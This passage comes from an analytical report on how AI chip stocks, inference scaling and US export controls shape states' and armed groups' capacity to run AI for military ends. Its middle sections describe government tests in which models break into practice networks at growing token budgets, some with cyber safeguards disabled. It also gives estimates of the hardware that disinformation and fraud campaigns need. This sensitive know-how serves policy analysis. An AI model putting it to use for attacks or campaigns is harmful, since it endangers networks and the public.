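| OpenAI's inference chips, autumn 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million | 400,000 to 300 million | 70,000 |

The interval is so wide that the absolute numbers are little more than illustrations. The ratios between the rows are more reliable, because an error in the conversion from tokens to people changes every row by the same factor. Under any conversion, Horinger can do about 5,000 times as much as the sixteen chips, and OpenAI's fleet can do about six times as much as Horinger.

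At the central rate, sixteen H100s would give an armed group the equivalent of a research department of about 230 people, limited to tasks that AI can already do, which is enough for many one-off tasks. If each worker needed a hundred times as much compute, the group would have only about two workers, and a project that had taken a week would take almost two years. Horinger would still have 12,000 workers, enough to staff several large projects at once.

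The estimate for the sixteen chips is probably too high, because it assumes that a small installation runs as efficiently as OpenAI's. The sixteen H200s that ran Kimi K3 have about the same rated speed as sixteen H100s. They produced 147 tokens a second, or 12.7 million a day, which is the output of about five digital workers. Tuning would narrow the gap, but a small installation would probably still run fewer digital workers per chip than a large one, because fewer simultaneous requests would share each reading of the weights.

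The limit on inference compute begins to matter for high-volume tasks such as monitoring sensor feeds. Checking one feed every hour, at 10,000 tokens a check, takes 240,000 tokens a day. At OpenAI's efficiency, one H100e generates about 40 million tokens a day, enough to cover about 165 feeds. At that rate, sixteen chips could cover 2,600 feeds, which might be all that a small army has, and Horinger could cover 13 million. At the speed measured for K3, the sixteen chips could cover only about 53.

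China has between 600 and 700 million surveillance cameras, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Checking them all hourly would take about 3.9 million H100e, more than the country's estimated stock. No government would do the job this way. ChinaTalk points out that cheap chips in or near the cameras can handle the initial detection, leaving data centers to recognize the same person or vehicle across many feeds. The example supports the premise that chips limit how much AI work a state can do, but only for large models. A state that can divide a task so that small models do most of it needs far fewer data center chips.

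### Idle chips

The word "utilization" covers several quantities in these calculations. Epoch AI's 5% to 30% is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve, and the rate of 15 workers per H100e already allows for it. ChinaTalk's demand-side article is concerned with how many chips are working at all. It builds up an estimate of China's stock from the AI services that people in China use:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
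2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep some capacity for peaks. The services therefore need about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training needs about 128,000 more, for a total of roughly 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips that China has acquired are working at any moment. The others are in transit, awaiting installation, between training runs or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives a stock of 2.8 million H100e.

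The result matches ChinaTalk's count of chips almost exactly, but the match is weak evidence. The 20% in the last step is a judgment based on conversations and common estimates. The stock would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk admits that both of its estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The number of copies depends heavily on whether the calculation uses a country's full stock of chips or only the part in use. The 431,000 H100e that serve users in China would support about 6.3 million digital workers at OpenAI's efficiency, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone supported in the autumn of 2025. If every chip inside China ran models at that efficiency, the number would be about 26 million. The lower figure is the better guide to what China does in peacetime, and even a fully mobilized country would not reach the higher one.

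Some companies can be short of chips even when the rate of use across the country is low. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot AI had the weights before anyone else but could not run enough copies. It then published them, which let other companies serve the model on their own chips. This is good evidence that chips limit deployment, at least for a single company, but weaker evidence that they limit a government, which could order other companies to lend their idle machines.

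### Memory bandwidth

China's position is better on memory bandwidth, which the H100e leaves out. Nvidia's H20 has a low calculating speed but very high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models. Newer American chips gain slightly less in bandwidth than in calculating speed. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100s by speed, but as 2.2 by bandwidth in Dean's table.

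If each of China's 1.5 million H20s counted as one H100, China's accessible stock would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e, and its share of the world total would rise from 14% to about 19%. The American lead would be smaller but still large.

Three things limit the benefit. First, bandwidth helps mainly in decode, while calculating speed matters more in prefill, when the model reads its prompt. Much high-volume military work, such as going through intercepted messages or satellite images, has long inputs and short outputs, so the H20's advantage would be smaller there than in a chatbot or a coding assistant. Second, China cannot easily add more fast memory of its own. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable HBM at 73 times Huawei's in 2026. Third, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented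 and unstable, and engineers who have to work around such faults get less out of the same hardware.

### Who uses the chips and who could take them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This makes it easier for the US government to control access, because a handful of companies can refuse a customer or close an account. However, the American armed forces do not necessarily have all of that computing power at their disposal.

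Chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) tracks use separately, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. The five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google devotes about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose advertisements and posts. A chip's user can also change quickly without a sale, which an inventory of owners would not show. In 2026 xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

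Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips by the headquarters of the company that owns them, but American companies often build data centers abroad, so its figures don't show where the chips are. Its Chinese category covers companies based in China and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI points out that the category does not mean the Chinese government owns the chips. Some chips counted as sold are also not yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

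ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimates that government surveillance, industrial systems and applications close to the military use 45,000 H100e in total, and marks this as its least certain number. If the number is even roughly right, these uses occupy less than 2% of the stock that Chinese users can access. The Chinese government could then multiply the PLA's share many times over by taking chips from civilian services, and the size of the national stock would be a poor guide to how much AI work the PLA does now.

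China has taken some steps toward central control. In 2022 it launched the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool computing power across the country as a grid pools electricity. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 300 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. By CSIS's conversion, this equals about 75,000 H100s, a small part of the national stock. CSIS suspects that the target may be deliberately understated, so the figure does not show how much computing power the state could direct.

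The roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese customers use abroad are the hardest for China to commandeer. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally permit such rentals, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. In a war, the data center's owner or the host government could cut off access within hours. China might therefore lose more than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate.

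## Experiments on how results change with computing power

Counting a state's chips shows how many tokens it can generate, but not how much its results improve when it uses more tokens on each task. Researchers can measure this by giving the same model the same tasks with different amounts of computing power. If results stop improving early, extra chips are useful only for taking on more tasks.

### Cyber tasks at different token budgets

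The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how computing power affects results on cyber tasks. Most of these tasks require a model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. This limit counts the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent rereads much of its own record at every step. Irregular, a security company, ran its own tasks for up to 1,000 turns.

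The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens per attempt)

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which would make b about 18 percentage points. In the tests themselves, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so the share of tasks solved at least once grew by about 11 points per tenfold increase. AISI says its samples are large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates.

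Even with the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid between less than $1 and nearly $100, depending on the task's difficulty. If a $10 attempt succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $33 on average. This cost per success first falls as the token limit rises, because nearly all attempts that stop too early fail. It later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

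Because the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the tokens used, a large state gains only a limited amount by concentrating its chips on one task. If b is 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a state that uses a hundred times as many tokens on an attempt as its rival raises its chance of success by at most 36 points. With the same tokens, it could instead attempt a hundred times as many separate tasks. An advantage in chips therefore helps more when there are many tasks to attempt than when there is only one, unless that one task is so hard that an attempt with few tokens has almost no chance.

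Later tests found no general ceiling. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. At 50 million tokens, all ten were still improving by more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, only three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had leveled off at a low level, and the newest, Mythos Preview, near the top.

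AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the effect of inference compute on a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that it completes with 80% success. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to 14. The budget rose twentyfold and the horizon about sevenfold, so the tokens budgeted per hour of task length roughly tripled.

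AISI also measured the fewest tokens used in any successful run of each task, and this number rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. This fits Redwood Research's view that larger tasks simply use more computing power. It is a weaker fit for Ord's scenario, in which work of a given size becomes a hundred times more expensive.

A better model can also succeed where an older one fails every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no planted weaknesses. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models completed the attack in every finished run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An actor with few chips may therefore gain more from new weights than from new hardware. AISI also found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about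 as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. An actor willing to wait for open-weight models to catch up may not need to steal a closed model's weights.

### Where extra tokens help least

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, with budgets far above the usual ones. The last column of the table shows their average gains, each divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget to put them on a common scale.

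| Test | Budgets compared (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
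| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The TerminalBench rate is extrapolated from a small increase in budget. Even so, the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be measurement error. On HealthBench, where a grader compares the model's advice with criteria written by doctors, every model's score leveled off within 16,000 tokens.

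McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets the model use them productively, for instance by running code, checking the result and trying again. They add that a better setup than their simple one might have shown further gains. Software engineering tasks offer plenty of chances to check, but the usual token budget for SWE-Bench Pro is already large enough to capture most of the benefit.

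Reliable feedback can matter as much as the number of tokens. In half of the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers raised its score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. An intelligence analyst judging whether an enemy general is bluffing does not get that kind of feedback.

The scoring also overstates how well models do on tasks without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer a model gave at any point. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A military staff gains little from buying ten assessments if it cannot tell which is best.

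A state with more chips cannot always solve a hard problem sooner by dividing the work among several copies of a model. On FrontierMath, ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget reached about 9 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each short attempt ended before it had got far enough. The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget, and some did worse.

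### Ten thousand agents and single prompts

OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 cover a much wider range of computing power. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The tokens used to find them would cost roughly $2,000 at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $200 a problem. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve.

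The September result was on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow by proving that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI started groups of agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about the related Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had the solution.

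The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI executives gave the cost as "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

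In October OpenAI released solutions or partial progress on 372 more problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

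Suppose an actor had a model as good as OpenAI's but could run it only as fast as the sixteen H200s described earlier ran Kimi K3. Those GPUs generated 16.8 tokens a second when serving one user and 12.7 million tokens a day when serving many.

| Result | Output tokens | Cost at public prices | Time on the sixteen H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average October result | 1 to 20 million | $100 to $1,000 | 17 hours to 14 days |
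| Euler equations | about 740 million | about $37,000 | 2 months |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | about $6.5 million | 28 years |

The Euler figures are estimates that assume each agent generated about 41 tokens a second, the average for Navier–Stokes if all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours.

An armed group with sixteen chips could thus do the October work and perhaps the Euler work, but not Navier–Stokes. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a proof in the middle range, whose prompt allowed up to 64 agents in parallel, not many more than the 54 requests that the sixteen H200s handled at once.

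Even the largest of these projects needs little computing power by a state's standards. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, about 900 H100e could generate 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. The newer model may need several times as much computing power per token, which would raise the number to several thousand H100e. The data center at Horinger has 81,000. A project on the scale of Navier–Stokes would be out of reach for most armed groups, but not for a middle power that had the model's weights. Getting the weights would be the main obstacle, because OpenAI had not released them and the state would have to steal them or wait a long time.

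The October results look less encouraging for an actor who needs one particular answer. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made reportable progress on about 9% of them. Only 63% of those results were full solutions. If the failures used as much computing power as the successes, each result cost 11 times the average, or between $1,100 and $11,000. That is still cheap, but OpenAI could publish whatever the model solved. A weapons laboratory with one obstacle in its design cannot switch to a different problem, so a low average cost is of little use if the model fails on that one.

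An actor with more chips can search more widely before it commits. OpenAI had some of this freedom in September, when it concentrated on the prize problem that looked most promising. Harder problems also seem to need more computing. One of the October results, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

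OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI did not report trying the problem with 100 agents and the same hints, so its account doesn't show whether 10,000 agents were necessary or only faster. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The AISI tests are better evidence of the effect of computing power alone, although they cover budgets thousands of times smaller.

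### Models under 30 billion parameters

An actor short of chips can also use a smaller model. *Small models, big threats*, by Prateek Puri of RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The scores of Meta's Llama models of different sizes also converged toward about 45%, while the best model on the list scored 52%.

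Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to these tests, so that the scores overstate the models' usefulness. Better training data, distillation and new architectures can also raise a small model's score, and the data do not separate their effects. To measure how much ability distillation preserves, researchers have to compare the original model with the one trained on its outputs. To measure the effect of compression, they have to compare one model before and after its weights are stored with fewer bits. Both comparisons need the same tasks and the same budget, and a ranking of thousands of unrelated models cannot replace them. Nor does a fall in the size needed for a modest score mean that a frontier model would keep its abilities after a tenfold reduction in size.

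In the paper's other experiment, Puri estimated how much hardware a malicious campaign would need. He divided historical cases of disinformation, voice cloning, fake images and fraud by targeted email into the texts, recordings and pictures a model would have to generate. He measured the computing power needed for each item on an Nvidia V100, an old data center chip, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Ten V100s, which would cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, were enough for the upper estimate of every campaign.

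This is a direct problem for premise 2, because running thousands of false accounts is a volume task. Each post is so short that even a large campaign needs little computing power. A country with a thousand times as many chips gains nothing once its posts outnumber the people willing to read them. A government also could not easily withhold so little hardware. Puri found that ordinary commercial and scientific work, such as transcribing calls to customer service centers, needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a control strict enough to stop the campaigns would stop that work too.

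The simulation assumes that the small models are good enough. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, which supports the assumption for short persuasive texts. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proved it for whole campaigns, which involve more than writing posts.

For long tasks, the indirect evidence suggests the opposite. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving long before the end. The two oldest of the six models tested on FrontierMath also tended to level off earlier than the newer four. AISI compared leading commercial models rather than small ones, but if weaker commercial models can't use extra tokens to make progress on a 20-hour attack or a hard proof, a model that fits on a laptop probably can't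 either.

More inference can narrow the gap between a small model and a large one, but according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. A small model also saves less computation than its file size suggests. A model with 30 billion weights has about 1/93 as many as Kimi K3, and at half a byte per weight it fits in 15 gigabytes of memory. But K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, so it does only about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token as the small model, assuming the small model uses all its weights. If the small model has to write four times as many tokens to reach the same answer, it does more arithmetic than K3.

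Small models therefore lower the minimum cost of running one copy more than they increase the work a large stock of chips can do. They matter most to actors with almost no hardware and in weapons that run models on board, where memory and electricity are scarce.

### From test scores to military effect

The tests with the largest gains had answers that a computer could check, such as whether a proof was valid or whether the model had retrieved the hidden text, which showed that it had broken into the system. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run at the first correct answer when the model was receiving feedback. In a war, an attacker may not know whether a stolen document is genuine or whether a radar it attacked is really disabled, so the attacker could stop too early or waste tokens on a system it has already compromised.

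Practice tasks also have solutions, which their designers either planted or at least know a good attacker could reach. A real air-defense network may have no flaw that an outsider can reach, in which case a larger budget only makes the failed attack more expensive. Zero Energy is more realistic in this respect than The Last Ones because AISI did not plant a route into it, but AISI still built the network for the test.

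In AISI's tests, a model can fail many times and return to the same target. A real defender who notices the first attempt may fix the flaw, disconnect the machine or feed the attacker false information. This could favor the side with fewer chips, if one attempt that is hard to detect achieves more than many that are easy to detect. It could also favor the side with more chips, if the defender changes its systems every day and the attacker has to restart its search each time. No experiment described here varied the computing power of both sides at once, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

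Mathematics is even further from military use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he had no doubt that some of their ideas would eventually have practical value. Producing such proofs for $1,000 each would not immediately make a state militarily stronger.

The experiments also provide little evidence about military volume tasks, which are the main subject of the argument about deployment scale. AISI measured how success on one task changes when a model gets more tokens, but not how much an army gains when it watches 10,000 sensor feeds instead of 1,000.

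## The effect of export controls on China's capacity to run models

In its tests, AISI could set exactly how many tokens each model received. The closest equivalent for a whole country is the US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. If chips limit how much AI work a state can do (premise 2), Chinese companies should have had to turn users away or pay unusually high prices for chips. If a few states can withhold chips (premise 3), China should have far fewer of them than it would have had without the controls.

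The effect of the controls is hard to measure because the United States changed the rules almost every year and Chinese buyers often anticipated the changes. Plans to control HBM leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, according to IFP, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Huawei also used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the bare processors, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

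### Limits on calculating speed

The first controls set limits on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, both of which matter for training. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the emphasis on exchange speed was a mistake, because manufacturers could understate it or sell chips whose speed could change after the sale. Regulators also underestimated how far a company could get with large numbers of slower chips. Nvidia modified the H100 slightly to meet the limits and sold it in China as the H800 for nearly seven months before the United States blocked those sales in October 2023.

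The revised rule limited a chip's total calculating speed and its calculating speed per unit of area, but not its memory. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had plenty of memory.

| Chip | Calculating speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | about 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

In *Ban the H20*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Somala reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100. The H20 also has about 18% more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s versus 3.4 TB/s), which is consistent with memory bandwidth limiting decode speed. The controls therefore allowed China to buy a chip that was poor at training but better than the banned H100 at much of inference.

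Somala adds that older chips lose their value for inference slowly. Calculating speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold, so a chip one generation old may still deliver 60% to 70% of the inference performance of a current one. Chips that Chinese companies bought before a ban therefore remain useful for years, and export controls take longer to affect inference than training. DeepSeek found a way to shrink the key-value cache by more than 90%, which lets old chips produce more tokens. But it also means that short tasks are limited by calculating speed instead of memory bandwidth, and the newest chips have a larger advantage in calculating speed.

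### The H20 in 2025

In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had outstanding orders for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. IFP argued that the sale was probably already illegal, because a separate rule banned exporting such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer" above a certain size. To stay below the limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers with fewer than 2,700 H20s each, which IFP thought unlikely because AI data centers benefit so much from scale.

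That reasoning is stronger for training than for inference. A site with 2,700 H20s has about 259 terabytes of memory, enough to hold more than 160 copies of Kimi K3's weights. A company that only wanted to serve users could have obeyed the size limit and lost little.

Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had stopped exports of the H20 chip on these grounds. The halt began in April and lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would license the H20, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

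A rough count suggests that the interruption mattered. IFP put the number of H20s in China before the order at about 1 million, and ChinaTalk later counted about 1.5 million. If both are right, some 800,000 of the chips on order never arrived. Those chips amount to only 120,000 H100e by calculating speed but more than 900,000 H100s by memory bandwidth, which is a large loss for a country whose whole domestic stock is about 1.8 million H100e. These figures don't separate Washington's share of the loss from Beijing's.

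### The H200 rule and what arrived

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export controls, put this into effect in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

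The rule also capped exports to China at 50% of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated American sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X at a little under two million in the previous year, which would put the cap at about 890,000 chips. Exporting that many would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity by even more because of the H200's memory.

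The 250% figure depends on an unusually low baseline. If 890,000 chips are two and a half times the baseline, the baseline is at most about 356,000 H100e. That might be a year's new supply, but it is only a fifth of what ChinaTalk estimates was already inside China. The full cap would have added about 50% to ChinaTalk's figure.

IAPS also calculated that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million monthly users with 100,000 H200s, about the number of users OpenAI reports. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e running its models in late 2025, so the calculation implies nearly five times as many users per chip. DeepSeek might manage that with an efficient model and users who ask short questions, but is unlikely to with agents that work for hours. The same 100,000 chips could check about 16 million sensor feeds an hour at OpenAI's efficiency.

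Few of these chips had reached mainland China by November. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible, although more buyers had licenses. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that their American licenses were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. In late August, Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

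Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the company gave no reason. At about $38,000 a chip, inferred from the price of an eight-chip server in China a year earlier, $2.4 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. This fits a Reuters report that several internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

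The $2.4 billion fits much less well with another Reuters figure. Two people told the agency that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That works out to $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have booked most of the sales of these chips in another period or to other buyers, or the count may be too high.

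The stockpile matters for the military argument because American export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the chips are there, they need only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and Beijing could give it within a day in a crisis. The table below shows how different deliveries would change the American lead, starting from about 14 million H100e in the United States and 1.8 million inside China at the end of 2025.

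| H200s delivered to the mainland | China's domestic stock (H100e) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | 7.8 to 1 |
| 100,000 (10,000 for each of the ten licensed companies) | 1.9 million | 7.4 to 1 |
| 700,000 (the Hong Kong stockpile as well) | 2.5 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 890,000 (the estimated cap) | 2.7 million | 5.2 to 1 |

The table omits everything else that either country added in 2026, but it shows that a single licensing decision could have removed about a third of the American lead. In practice, the decision removed very little of it.

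### Rented chips abroad

Export law applies to goods that cross a border, and a rented chip stays where it is. For nearly twenty years, providing cloud computing power did not count as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Chinese company could not import an advanced Nvidia chip, and since November 2023 its subsidiaries abroad had needed a license to receive one. BIS had to remind exporters of this license requirement in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. However, a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company.

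The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for buyers under restrictions. ChinaTalk's figure of about 1 million H100e rented abroad suggests that they use it on a large scale. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate such access, but BIS acted before the Senate did. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an attempt to close a "cloud loophole".

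A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license from anyone, anywhere in the world, who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on physical shipments. The rule also applies after the first sale, so an owner who switches from Japanese customers to Chinese ones may need a license too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

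"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed. An earlier rule set a quota of 790 million units, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that ratio, the new threshold is about 760 chips. That many chips could hold nearly forty copies of Kimi K3's weights and, at OpenAI's efficiency, generate about 30 billion tokens a day, so the rule leaves plenty of room for one-off tasks.

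The threshold is a real obstacle for volume tasks. It applies to each data center, and BIS counts sites that share work over a network as one, so Chinese customers would need more than 1,300 separate small sites to replace the million H100e they now rent. Inference can run at scattered sites, but finding, checking and paying that many suppliers would take a lot of work, and the customers would have to use shell companies to hide their identities.

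The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can run a language model, and a data center's owner would have to monitor customers to know which they are running. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies that file monthly reports do not need this license.

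Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or end the service, so most of the effect is still to come. But suppliers have already begun to restrict access. Before the rule appeared, Nvidia had been pressing its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their capacity for customers outside China (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). A week after the rule took effect, chip sellers were reportedly refusing to supply specialist cloud companies that gave any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled (cited in AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*).

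Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most specific forecast of harm from any Chinese developer, but it concerns how fast Moonshot can develop models rather than how many copies it can run. Development and inference compete for the same chips, so a company that loses a third of its computing power can either serve fewer customers to protect its research or release models less often to keep its customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and keep inference abroad, which would make sense if they can still use small foreign sites under the threshold.

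### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's figure is about 460,000. Using Epoch AI's median instead, smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China, and the share runs from 18% to 54% across Epoch AI's range. The median is at least six times the number of H200s that Chinese companies appear to have received legally by November 2026.

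A later count, which includes most of another year of smuggling, is higher. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure covers the electricity used by whole data centers, it corresponds to 1.1 to 1.4 million H100e, depending on the chips. That would fall within Epoch AI's range.

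Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of enforcement, but it weakens premise 3 much less. At the top of Epoch AI's range, China would have had about 3 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, and the United States would still have had nearly five times as much. Smuggling this much compute would greatly increase the capacity of a smaller state or one branch of an army. Even 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate is over 26,000 H100e, enough to run about 400,000 digital workers at OpenAI's efficiency.

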